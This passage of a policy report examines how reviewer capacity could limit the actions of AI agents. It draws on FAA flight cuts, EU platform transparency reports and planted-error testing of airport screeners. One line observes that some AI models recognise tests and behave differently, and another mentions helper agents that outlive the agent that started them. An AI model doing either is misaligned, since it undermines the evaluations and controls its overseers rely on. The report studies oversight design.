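|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 4% | 4% |
| 11 November | 6% | 6% |
| 13 November | 8% | 6% |
| 14 November | 10% | 6% |
| 15 November | 10% | 3% |

The main published measure was the number of "staffing triggers", which Mahomet Daily describes as alerts that a facility lacks the controllers for normal service. The count reached a record 81 on 8 November, fell to 11 on 11 November, and was 13 the next day (FAA, 2025). According to the FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order*, the agency held the cut at 6% and then lowered it to 3% because staffing was returning to normal. It lifted the order a few days later, when its staffing data matched conditions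 before the shutdown.

The FAA ordered the 6% cut without waiting for a collision. It cited growing delays, fatigue and unpredictable shortages, and doubted that the system could keep handling the same volume of traffic. This kind of early action was missing in the San Francisco blackout.

However, the cuts did not account for differences in staffing between airports. If one airport has all its controllers at work and another has only 60% of its usual number, a 6% cut at both delays passengers needlessly at the first and leaves the second with 94% of its flights. NATA's *FAA Issues Revised Order Impacting GA and Part 135 Operations* (2025) explains that the revised order also allowed the FAA to slow traffic further when staffing triggers occurred. The FAA also restricted some visual approaches at the affected facilities. These local measures come closer to a capacity-linked permission than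 the national percentage does.

A staffing trigger also measures how many controllers are available rather than how many mistakes they make, so a facility with a full but exhausted shift might not report one. The FAA's safety staff recommended the drop to 3% after reviewing the data, rather than calculating it automatically from the number of triggers. This let them consider fatigue and delays as well, but airlines could not predict the next week's limit.

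The FAA received reports that some airlines had not complied with the flight cuts and said it was considering enforcement. Fines could reach $75,000 for each flight over the limit, according to PolicyRisk's *FAA Cuts Flights by 10% to Fix Controller Shortage Mess*. The cuts were too brief to tell whether they prevented any accidents, but they show that a regulator can tighten a limit across a whole industry within days and relax it almost as quickly.

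### Which of these exist for AI systems?

NuScale needed a realistic simulator and a reactor that stays safe while its crew decides what to do. The FAA needed a current measure of staffing, the authority to order cuts in air traffic, and a safe place for aircraft to wait.

A realistic test is often easier to build for AI reviewers than for reactor operators. Someone who checks AI-drafted X-ray reports already works at a screen, so a hospital can test them in the same software using old images with known diagnoses. Anthropic did much the same with its permission prompts. The harder part is keeping the result valid, because an AI company can replace its model in an afternoon, whereas a control room may stay the same for years.

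Permission to use AI could carry conditions like those on NuScale's approval. Suppose the hospital with ten reviewers shows that they can check 720 drafts a day with a 90% catch rate. The permission would list what that result depended on, such as the software version, the mix of scans and the reviewers' other duties. The hospital would have to repeat the test if a new version wrote longer or more persuasive reports, but not if it only changed the colour of a button. Until the hospital had repeated a required test, it would keep the old version or process fewer drafts.

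Companies that use AI usually have the data to measure oversight capacity live, since their software can record how many cases are waiting, how long each review takes and who is logged in, but regulators mostly don't have that data. The FAA could count its own shortages because it employs the air traffic controllers, whereas the robotaxi companies would not tell a senator how often their staff step in. A rule for AI would have to require companies to report the data and let someone outside the company check it.

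California can shrink a robotaxi fleet, but few other regulators have the authority to order a company to run an AI system 6% less. A manager inside the company could do it at once, but would have to explain the lost output. The FAA doesn't have that conflict when it cuts flights, because it doesn't sell tickets.

Whether an AI system can slow down safely depends on its task. Radiologists can write reports themselves while the AI's drafts wait, and a coding agent can usually pause between commands. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never begun. It is better to limit how many such tasks start, as air traffic control does with flights, so that those under way can finish.

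How small a crew can be depends most on what happens when nobody responds. If a coding agent works on a copy of a project and needs approval to publish anything, a reviewer's absence delays the work. But if the agent may publish unless someone objects within ten minutes, every mistake it makes while the reviewer is absent gets published. NuScale's argument for a small crew could apply to the first agent but not the second, even if both use the same model and have the same reviewers.

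### Crews that know they are being watched

NuScale's operators knew they were being tested. They expected something to go wrong, observers were watching, and they had practised for 30 hours shortly before. An operator on a real night shift may have seen nothing unusual for months. A good simulator result therefore may not predict how the same person will perform at work.

How much this matters depends on what the test is for. NuScale wanted to know whether three people could do all the work of a bad emergency in the time available. A crew that runs out of time in the simulator, even when trying harder because someone is watching, would almost certainly run out of time in the plant, so failing is strong evidence that the crew is too small. Passing shows that an alert crew can do the work, but it doesn't show whether the crew will be alert in the plant.

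The difference is tolerable for a reactor that needs no action for 72 hours, because a crew that is slow to notice a problem still has time to recover. It is much less tolerable for someone approving an agent's commands, because one careless click can cause harm. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by not telling its testers what it was measuring. If they had known what to look for, they would probably have scored far better, and the result would have been less useful.

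A regulator could use an announced test to set a team's maximum caseload, and unannounced checks during normal work to set its current limit. Suppose reviewers checking 72 drafts a day catch 90% of errors when they know they are being tested, but only 70% in their ordinary work. If the hospital must catch 85%, its reviewers have shown they can meet that standard, but they aren't meeting it day to day. The hospital would have to reduce the caseload, or find out what else differs between the two situations, before using the system at full volume.

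Some AI models can recognise a test and act differently, a problem NuScale did not face because a reactor behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. The errors reviewers see in a simulator may therefore be easier to catch than the ones they will meet at work, or different in kind. Replaying outputs from real use avoids much of this problem, provided someone has since established which were wrong.

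## Testing reviewers: content moderation reports and planted threats at airports

NuScale showed its test results to the regulator because it wanted an exemption. Most companies that employ reviewers have no such reason to reveal how well those reviewers perform. An outsider who wants to know can require the company to publish figures about its staff, as the EU does with social media platforms, or show the staff known errors and count how many they catch, as airports do with images of weapons.

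### What platforms must publish

On a large platform, software removes some posts by itself and flags others for human moderators, who also handle complaints. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes platforms publish figures on both the software and the moderators.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires most online services that carry or store users' content to report at least once a year on how many notices of illegal content they received, what they restricted, the median time they took to act, and the accuracy and likely error rate of their automated tools. Article 42 requires very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months and to state how many people moderate content in each official EU language. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains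 that these platforms must also describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support.

The reports therefore cover staffing and turnaround, but cover errors only for the software. No platform has to publish what share of harmful posts its moderators miss.

The nearest substitute is the number of decisions that platforms reverse on appeal, which X has used as its error indicator for both people and software. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. But people mostly appeal when a platform removes something of theirs, so appeals reveal far less about harmful posts that a moderator saw and left up.

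Turnaround figures can mislead too. In an older report, X reported a median of zero hours for acknowledging removal orders from authorities, because software sends the receipt. The median time to handle orders about illegal or harmful speech, which does depend on how fast people work, ranged from 5.7 to 46.8 hours depending on the country.

The breakdown by language is more useful. X's report listed 1,275 moderators worldwide, of whom at most three had professional-level Italian. As with robotaxi assistants, keeping one post staffed around the clock takes just over four full-time employees, so X could not always have had one of the three at work, which the total of 1,275 does not show.

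### TikTok and Meta in 2026

Platforms used to choose their own layout for these reports. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates. The first reports to use them appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, and a second set followed in August.

TikTok's August report lists 3,738 moderators for the EU, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported about 5,900, according to articles in the trade publication Social Media Today. The accuracy figures below are from the February reports, which *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared across eight platforms.

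| | TikTok | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly EU users, first half of 2026 | 189 million | 264 million | 297 million |
| Moderators, first half of 2026 | 3,738 | about 5,900, shared with Instagram | about 5,900, shared with Facebook |
| Accuracy of automated moderation, second half of 2025 | 91.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 97.6% | 96% | 97% |
| Recall | 93.8% | 52% | 73% |

Comparing a company with its own past is fairly safe. TikTok had 6,354 EU moderators in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*) and has since cut that number by 41%. Meta had about 7,700 in March 2026 and has since cut that number by 23%.

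Comparing the two companies is harder. TikTok has one moderator for about every 51,000 EU users. Meta's ratio depends on how many people use both of its platforms, which the user counts don't show. It could be anywhere from one moderator for about every 50,000 people, if every Facebook user is also on Instagram, to one for about every 95,000, if nobody uses both. Other platforms count moderators differently. X's moderators work on cases from all over the world, and YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do.

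The workload per moderator is also unclear. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. The remaining 6.1 million or so come to roughly 13 per moderator per working day. This figure excludes uploads that moderators checked and left up, so it can't show whether their workload is light or how long they spend on each upload.

Precision is the share of the software's removals that were correct. Recall, or catch rate, is the share of rule-breaking posts that the software found. The companies seem to have measured different things, so TikTok's 93.8% may not be comparable with Facebook's 52%. If TikTok calculated all three of its figures from the same posts, nearly all of those posts must have broken the rules. For every 1,000 rule-breaking posts, its software missed 62 and wrongly removed about 23 harmless ones, for a total of 85 errors.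 An accuracy of 91.8% means that errors made up 8.2% of all the posts, so there were only about 1,037 posts in total.

The same calculation for Facebook gives 502 errors for every 1,000 rule-breaking posts. For accuracy to round to 100%, those errors must be spread over at least 100,000 posts, so no more than about one post in 100 broke the rules. Facebook's sample looks like ordinary traffic, while TikTok's looks like posts already flagged as suspicious, which are much easier to score well on. YouTube's figures are even stranger, with a recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements.

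Even the counts of moderation decisions are doubtful, although the European Commission says the new format makes it easy to compare them across platforms on subjects such as scams. Platforms must also send an explanation of each decision to a public database, so the database and the reports should agree. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules in the second half of 2025, but the database held only 169 million. Snapchat reported 20 million, and the database held 0.7 million. TikTok also gave its software's accuracy by country instead of by language, as the template specifies, so nobody can check whether languages with few moderators have more errors.

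### Audits and enforcement

Article 37 requires every very large platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. An auditor can compare the moderator count with employment records and check how the company calculated its medians. The audit report on X for August 2024 to June 2025, for example, describes the auditor's tests and their results. KPMG (2026) finds that audit results across the industry are steadily improving, but that content moderation and transparency reporting remain difficult.

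Auditors check whether a company meets its legal duties, and the DSA sets no minimum number of moderators or minimum catch rate. An auditor can therefore confirm that a platform has 3,738 moderators without having to decide whether that is enough.

The European Commission once acted on a fall in staffing. In May 2024 it demanded details and internal documents from X, after X's own report showed that the company had cut its moderators by almost 20% in about half a year and reduced its coverage of EU languages from 11 to seven. The Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* cites that report as the reason. The Commission might not have noticed the cuts if X had not been required to publish the report.

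But the request did not stop the decline. X's moderator count fell from 2,294 in November 2023 to 1,059 in its report for the second half of 2025, according to Social Media Today. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches that included the misleading design of its blue checkmarks, as eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* records. Moderator numbers were not among the grounds. The plan X then had to produce concerns transparency and researchers' access to data, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

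### Fictional weapons in real bags

Airport X-ray screeners have a similar task to moderators, since almost everything they see is harmless. Many airports test them with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag while a screener is looking at it. The screener then either reports the threat or lets the bag pass, and sees a message that the image was a test and whether they missed it. If they reported it, they look at the real bag again. The computer records each result along with the screener, the time and the type of weapon.

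These are planted errors in live work, which Spain's AI agency would allow only in test environments. The airport version is safe because the weapon exists only on the screen and the software reveals that it is fake before anyone acts on the screener's answer. A hospital could do the same with software that puts a mistake into a draft X-ray report, waits for the reviewer's decision, and then restores the original draft for a proper review. No patient would receive the false report as long as the software always restored the original. The immediate message may also help reviewers stay alert, since feedback reduced the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments.

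Threat image projection tests only whether a person recognises a weapon on a screen. It can't reveal a scanner that fails to show the weapon, or a colleague who searches a suspicious bag badly. An undercover test can, because someone posing as a passenger tries to carry a hidden item through the whole checkpoint. Similarly, a planted error in the review queue would not expose a robotaxi that fails to request help when it needs it, but a difficult scene in front of the car might.

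The best-known results come from undercover tests of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports. In June 2015, ABC News reported that investigators from the Department of Homeland Security had got mock weapons and explosives past TSA staff in 67 of 70 tests. In one test, an investigator set off an alarm, but the officer who then searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The department reassigned TSA's acting head and ordered new training for screeners.

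Screeners caught three in 70, or 4%. If the tests were a random sample, the true rate would very probably be below 12%, but they weren't random, because investigators look for weaknesses. The tests show that skilled people who know the procedures could usually get through, but they don't measure what share of ordinary passengers' weapons TSA missed.

In 2017, ABC News reported that a new round of tests had gone somewhat better, with a failure rate around 80%. The detailed results are secret. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2019 that TSA had not formally resolved any of nine weaknesses that its own undercover testers had referred for action since 2015. TSA's managers learned about the problems from the tests, but no rule attached consequences to the results. If the number of passengers allowed through a checkpoint had depended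 on its test score, TSA would have had a much stronger reason to fix the weaknesses.

Secrecy is useful here because publishing the catch rate for each type of weapon would help attackers choose one. Publishing a platform's catch rate for each language would likewise help people choose a language in which to evade moderation. A regulator can review these results in confidence and publish only whether the company passed, but the public then has to trust the regulator.

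### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a hospital may use its X-ray software only if each reviewer catches at least 90% of serious errors. A reviewer who catches all ten planted errors in a test may still fall short of that standard, because someone with a true catch rate of only 80% would get the same result about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power).

Testers usually want that kind of luck to be rarer than 5%, which they call 95% confidence. If r is the required catch rate, a reviewer who is exactly at r catches n planted errors in a row with probability r to the power n. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

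n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln r

rounded up to a whole number. For 90%, ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln 0.9 is −0.105, so n is 28.4, or 29 planted errors. If the tester allows one miss, the test has to be longer.

| Required catch rate | Planted errors if the reviewer may miss none | If the reviewer may miss one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A short test that allows no misses fails many good reviewers. Someone who catches 95% of errors meets the 90% standard, but has only a 23% chance of catching 29 out of 29. A hospital that used this test would restrict most of its competent staff. With 200 planted errors and up to 12 misses allowed, the same person would pass about 80% of the time, while someone who catches only 90% would still pass less than 5% of the time. A fair test therefore needs far more than the minimum of 29 planted errors.

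Each of those errors takes up working time. If the hospital plants one error a day in each reviewer's work, it needs 29 working days to support a 90% catch rate for one reviewer, and 299, more than a working year, to support 99%. Pooling ten reviewers' results would cut the 299 days to 30. But a pooled result can hide a weak reviewer. If nine reviewers catch everything and the tenth catches half, the team catches 95%.

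Anthropic planted only one dangerous command per person in its coding-agent experiment, so the result is precise for the group but provides almost no information about any one tester. That may be enough if the permission belongs to an organisation, provided the software assigns cases to reviewers at random.

Each kind of error also needs its own test. Catching 29 out of 29 missed fractures doesn't show that a reviewer would catch missed tumours. If the hospital wants to show a 90% catch rate for each of five kinds of error, it needs 145 planted errors, 29 of each kind.

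### Rare errors are harder to catch

Planting more errors each day finishes a test sooner, but it also changes how people search. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment in *Nature* in which volunteers looked for tools among pictures of other objects, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

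Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people began to demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, as the cytology screeners did when they sped up, but remained just as able to tell targets from harmless objects. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of the misses were hasty key presses, and the effect largely disappeared when they let people correct their last answer. Wolfe's group then found that it persisted in harder searches, even when people could correct their answers. An undo button is easy to add and probably worth having, but it is unlikely to solve the problem.

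The effect also occurs among experts at work. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. An auditor who saw only that session would have reported a catch rate of 88%, when the rate in ordinary work was 70%.

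So frequent planting can inflate the measured rate. Suppose a reviewer at the hospital with ten reviewers checks 72 drafts a day, about two of which contain a serious mistake. Planting one error a day brings the total to about three, which probably changes little. Planting seven a day would bring it to about nine, or one draft in eight. The hospital could then finish a 29-error test in just over four days, but it would be measuring a reviewer who expects to find something wrong every hour.

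If the hospital plants seven errors a day all year, and reviewers can't tell them from real ones, the high catch rate applies to the real errors too. Planting then improves oversight as well as measuring it, though it takes some reviewing time. The rate is misleading if the hospital plants errors for one week before an inspection and then goes back to normal. Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback kept people alert to rare targets afterwards. As a compromise, a hospital might start each shift with ten minutes of such practice and leave those answers out of the official score.

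### How companies could game the results

Once a permission depends on a score, everyone involved has a reason to raise the score, and making reviewers better is only one way to do that.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the test items. A screener who has seen the same fictional gun five times is identifying it from memory. According to the GAO, TSA expanded its library of test images from about 200 to about 2,400 in the early 2000s. Screeners can also recognise testers. In April 2006, TSA's operations centre emailed airports a warning that undercover tests were under way and described some of the testers. TSA denied that this was a tip-off. In 2016 the GAO reported that tests by an outside contractor had raised doubts about the pass rates airports recorded when their own staff ran the tests.

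The remedy is to use outside testers and fresh items, preferably real mistakes that someone found later. The tester can also use a few items twice to check whether reviewers recognize them. If reviewers catch 75% of errors the first time and 95% the second, only the first figure should count.

A company may instead choose which results an outsider sees. It could run a 29-error test ten times and submit the best attempt. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 90% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on each attempt, but a 38% chance of getting at least one perfect score across ten attempts. TikTok's accuracy figures show how much the choice of sample matters even when nobody means to cheat.

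To prevent this, the outsider should announce the number of tests in advance, count all of them, and draw cases at random from the complete log, including those that reviewers approved. The company must not be able to alter the log before the draw. Trujillo and colleagues suggest cryptographic hashing for platforms' report files, which gives each file a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits it. A company could send its regulator a fingerprint of the review log every night. If someone deleted an embarrassing case a month later, the log would no longer match the fingerprint the regulator already held.

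The hardest trick to spot is temporarily moving staff. A platform that expects an audit of its German queue could assign its best moderators to it for a month and give them twice as long for each post. The score would be genuine, but it wouldn't reflect how well the queue is normally moderated. Moderation of other queues might also get worse during that month.

An outside tester can counter this by planting errors in every queue and on every shift throughout the year, without telling the company when. The logs should also record who reviewed each case and how long it took. If reviews took three minutes each during the audit and one minute in other months, the audit score applies only to three-minute reviews. The regulator could then let the company keep its permission but limit it to the number of cases its staff can check at three minutes each, about a third of the number it had been handling.

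## Proposals to limit AI agents by reviewer capacity

To limit a company to the number of cases its staff can check properly, someone has to work out that number and decide what happens when the work exceeds it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* contains the most direct proposal so far for doing this with AI agents. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the report for Australia's industry department in August 2026. It presents its safeguards as options for companies and is not government policy.

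### A maximum load for each reviewer

Agents can act faster than people can check them, and adding agents adds more actions to check. The Gradient Institute calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can start long before anything visibly goes wrong. It proposes capping each reviewer's load at what they can sustain in a given period, with a separate cap for each risk tier. For example, a company might decide that one reviewer can handle 60 customer refunds a day but only ten changes to a live database.

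The company would then track how long requests wait, how many approvals reviewers give per hour, how long they spend on each case, how often they escalate a case or override the agent, and what share of planted errors they catch. Only the last directly measures how well reviewers catch errors, but the others are always available and can reveal problems sooner. The metrics are most useful together, since a shorter wait is an improvement only if reviewers still spend as long on each case.

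When the load exceeds the maximum, the company must slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. Slowing the agents lets reviewers catch up after a busy hour, but not if agents propose 500 actions every day and reviewers can check only 400, because the queue then grows by 100 a day. New reviewers take time to train. Pausing some agents works immediately if the company has already decided which work can wait.

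The institute also suggests a test that could help a company find the right maximum. Experts re-examine old cases without time pressure, and the company compares their findings with what reviewers caught under a normal workload. If the experts find 20 harmful actions and the reviewers caught 11 of them, the catch rate is 55%. The company can then lower the workload and test again.

The main weakness is that the company sets its own maximum. A manager who is behind on refunds could raise it from 60 to 90, and nobody outside the company would know.

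### What other proposals make permission depend on

The 2026 Singapore consensus on AI safety proposes that an agent earn its autonomy through its record instead of getting it by default. The Gradient Institute considers a similar idea, assessing an agent like an apprentice, but points out that an employer can't hold software accountable the way it can a person.

The record also looks better where reviewers catch fewer errors, as with the logs at the two X-ray hospitals, so a rule based on it would give an agent more freedom where it has less supervision. A company can correct for this by dividing the recorded errors by the catch rate (80 errors at a catch rate of 80% and ten at 10% both give an estimate of 100), but only if it tests its reviewers to measure that rate.

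*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, proposes certificates and describes five levels of autonomy based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator directs the work and the agent helps on request. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or before taking a consequential action. An observer can only watch or press an emergency stop.

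A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent does not exceed the claimed level. The outside body would run private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer later gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can change a database, the developer would have to renew the certificate.

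The certificate covers the agent but not the people who oversee it. An approver who receives ten requests a day has the same role as one who receives a thousand, and Feng and colleagues list how to prevent rubber-stamping as an open question. Mitchell and colleagues criticise such scales for overlooking what each role demands. An approver has to judge every decision as an expert would, foresee side effects and keep track of the agent's whole plan. A certificate could include the reviewers in its description of the environment, so that halving their number would also require a renewal.

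The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) focuses on the reviewer. It argues that rules should require "a demonstrated ability to override the system", and that people who supervise AI should regularly do the work without it, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts and becomes worse at noticing what a draft has left out.

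An ability test of this kind sets a minimum standard but doesn't limit volume, so one excellent lawyer could pass it and then receive 2,000 contracts a day to review. Working unaided also reduces capacity, since reviewers who spend a tenth of their time on it can check a tenth fewer cases. This is probably worthwhile, because the catch rate may decline without it.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary from the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, would rely on lawsuits. Htin's complaint is that laws require oversight without making sure that anyone has the capacity for it. American courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if

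B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Htin argues that B is unclear for AI oversight, because nobody has settled what a reasonable reviewer should do. Courts should therefore expect the company using the system to design the reviewer's job around what people can manage, and to train reviewers for the system's failures. A company that put a "warm body" in the role, with no real influence, would be liable. After an unexplained harm, the developer would also have to show that it had followed a recognised safety standard.

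Liability gives a company a reason to limit what its agent may do, but doesn't itself set a limit. It works best for large losses that someone can trace. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal its denials, and even fewer would sue over a $350 blood test.

### Has anyone adopted a capacity condition?

There seems to be no regulator, insurer or AI company that already makes an agent's permissions depend on measured reviewer capacity. Some come close.

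The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), expects organisations to give reviewers a "manageable caseload" and enough time. Its *Human review*, part of its guidance on AI audits, also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers who disagree with the AI receive misleading information, to test whether their judgement has any real effect. But the guidance doesn't require the system to do less when the caseload becomes unmanageable. *What new ICO and CMA guidance means*, the law firm Knights' account of newer UK guidance on agents, emphasises reviewers' training and their authority to change a decision.

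In its voluntary framework for AI agents, the Singapore government agency IMDA acknowledges that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It therefore asks organisations to choose checkpoints where a person must approve, such as before an irreversible step. This approach reduces the number of checks, whereas a regulator could instead call for agents to take fewer actions.

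Under the EU AI Act, a provider could put a caseload limit in its instructions for use, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that this would achieve much. It argues that providers must design oversight measures but deployers have no clear duty to implement them, because the general duty to follow instructions may not extend to setting up complex oversight. That doubt is reasonable for an elaborate monitoring system, but less convincing for a simple instruction such as "no more than 60 cases per reviewer per day", which a deployer can follow without setting anything up.

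Some AI products already adjust autonomy automatically. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after its automated check has blocked several actions. This responds to the agent's behaviour, whereas a capacity-linked permission would also respond when the user began approving everything.

Insurers could require a caseload limit without waiting for legislation. Htin notes that insurers already apply something like the Hand formula, since a company will pay for a precaution if it reduces the premium by more than it costs. But insurance contracts are usually private, so outsiders might not know whether an insurer had required a limit.

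### Six reviewers and 2,000 actions

Suppose a company limits its agents to the number of actions its reviewers can check. It has six reviewers, each with 360 minutes a day to check the agents' proposed actions, and a proper check takes four minutes. If they worked every minute, they could check 540 actions a day (6 × 360 ÷ 4). The company plans for 70% of that, or 378, because requests don't arrive evenly and some take longer than four minutes.

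The spare 30% shortens waits considerably. For one reviewer with randomly timed requests and widely varying review times, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about nine minutes at 70% load and 76 minutes at 95%. Six reviewers who share a queue have shorter waits, but these also rise steeply as the load approaches 100%.

The agents propose 2,000 consequential actions a day, of which 1%, or 20, would cause harm. The company could check some actions and let the rest run, check all of them hastily, or permit only as many as its reviewers can check properly.

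| | Reviewed | Run unchecked | Catch rate | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check 378 carefully and let the rest run | 378 | 1,622 | 80% | about 17 |
| Rush through all 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 15% | 17 |
| Permit only 378 | 378 | 0 | 80% | about 0.8 |

If the company lets the remaining 1,622 actions run unchecked, about 16 of them are harmful, and reviewers miss roughly one more among the actions they do check. If it rushes reviewers through every action, they have 65 seconds for each. A catch rate of 15% seems plausible at that pace, since Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of obviously dangerous commands.

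Checking only some actions and rushing through all of them stop about the same amount of harm, because checking 19% of actions with an 80% catch rate stops about 15% of the harm. If reviewers still caught 30% of harmful actions when they rushed, rushing through everything would be better than checking only some, but 14 harmful actions would still get through.

Permitting only 378 actions reduces the harm by a factor of about 22. Much of the reduction comes from the agents taking about a fifth as many actions. But each proposed action the company deals with is also about four times less likely to cause harm, at 0.2% instead of 0.85%.

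Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to explore what happens when software sends more and more actions to a reviewer who gets tired. It covered 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to be difficult, and assumed that the reviewer's catch rate after n reviews is

the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (n − C)

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. Up to that point the reviewer catches everything. With C at 25, the catch rate falls to 60% by the 45th review and stays at 20% from the 65th onwards. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% that the software rated riskiest, and letting the others run, let 42% through.

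Turan modelled the reviewer and didn't test real people, so the result follows largely from the assumption about fatigue. It still shows that more human review can make a system less safe if fatigue works roughly as assumed. Under a capacity-linked permission, the remaining 36% of actions would wait instead of running unchecked. That would prevent more harm, but the company would lose the benefit of the safe actions among them.

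### The tier sets the catch rate and capacity sets the volume

The limit follows from a formula:

permitted actions per day = reviewers on duty × minutes each × 70% ÷ minutes per case

The risk tier enters through the minutes per case. It sets the catch rate that reviewers must reach, and tests show how long they need to reach it. With invented figures for three tiers, the limits might be:

| What the action could do | Required catch rate | Minutes per case | Limit with six reviewers | Limit with four |
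|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that is easy to undo | None, but auditors check a sample | None | None | None |
| Harm that is expensive to undo | 80% | 4 | 378 | 252 |
| Irreversible harm | 95% | 12 | 126 | 84 |

The limits in the lower two rows each apply only if reviewers do nothing else. Both kinds of action draw on the same 1,512 minutes a day (6 × 360 × 70%). If the agents propose 60 irreversible actions, checking them takes 720 minutes, which leaves time for 198 of the less serious kind. If reviewers can't reach 95% however long they take, the limit for irreversible actions is zero. Agents could still gather information, but a person would have to make the decision and carry it out.

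If two of the six reviewers call in sick, the limit for expensive-to-undo actions drops from 378 to 252 that morning. At four minutes each, 378 checks would take 1,512 minutes, and the other four reviewers have only 1,440 even without breaks. The company's software would start fewer new tasks and pause the lowest-priority agents, but let tasks already under way finish. Two temporary reviewers wouldn't restore the old limit until they had passed the same tests.

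The limit also falls if reviewers become less accurate. Suppose all six are at work but now catch only 65% of planted errors at four minutes per case, and need six minutes to catch 80% again. The limit is then 252, the same as if two of them were absent. If extra time doesn't help, the agents have to stop taking these actions until better training or information raises the catch rate.

A single limit has to cover all of a company's agents. Some agents can start others to help with a task, so if each agent had its own limit of ten actions, one agent could start nine more and the group could take a hundred actions in total. The Gradient Institute recommends caps on the number of such helpers, partly because they can keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

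### What it would cost a small company

Suppose each reviewer costs $400 a day. The six reviewers then cost $2,400 a day, or about $6.35 for each of the 378 actions. That is very little for a loan decision but too much for a $10 refund. The company would need 32 reviewers, at $12,800 a day, to run all 2,000 actions with the same care.

The Hand formula gives a rough idea of when the expense is reasonable. The six reviewers stop about three harmful actions a day, at a cost of about $800 per action. If the average harmful action would cost someone more than that, a company that skipped the reviews would be negligent. If it would cost $50, the company should find a cheaper safeguard.

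A small company with only one reviewer has no review capacity when that person is ill, and small companies have to spread the cost of testing over fewer cases. Exempting them would be simple, but a customer can lose as much from a small lender's mistake as from a large one's.

A cautious default limit may be a better answer. In the worked example, tests support a limit of 63 cases per reviewer per day. A regulator could let any company use a limit of, say, 40 without testing its reviewers, and require tests only from companies that want more. Several small companies could also share a review service that covers for absences. Someone would then have to count each reviewer's cases across all clients, as US rules require for people who read cervical cancer slides.

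Many companies that use agents already pay people to check them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. For companies like these, the new expenses would be testing how much reviewers can handle and delaying work until reviewers are available.

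### Safe actions that have to wait

In the worked example, 1,622 actions wait each day and about 1,606 of them are harmless, so the limit delays 99 harmless actions for every harmful one. If a harmful action costs $1,000 on average, the limit is worthwhile only if delaying a harmless action costs less than about $10.

That is a serious objection to sending every action through one queue, and the best response is to send fewer. The Gradient Institute would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for those that are irreversible, unfamiliar, high-impact, external to the organisation or uncertain. If 1,500 of the 2,000 actions were easy to undo, only 500 would need approval. Reviewers could check 378 of those, leaving 122 waiting instead of 1,622.

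This gives companies a reason to call as many actions as possible "easy to undo", or to split a $10,000 payment into ten $1,000 payments that each fall below a threshold. The regulator should therefore define the tiers, and auditors should check a sample of the actions that ran without approval. A company that repeatedly used the wrong tier would have to send more of its actions to reviewers.

Waiting for a reviewer can be dangerous. If an agent notices that a hacker is using an employee's account, a two-hour wait could do more harm than a mistake. The agent's permissions can cover such emergencies in advance. For instance, it might be allowed to lock the account, which takes a minute to reverse, but not to delete it.

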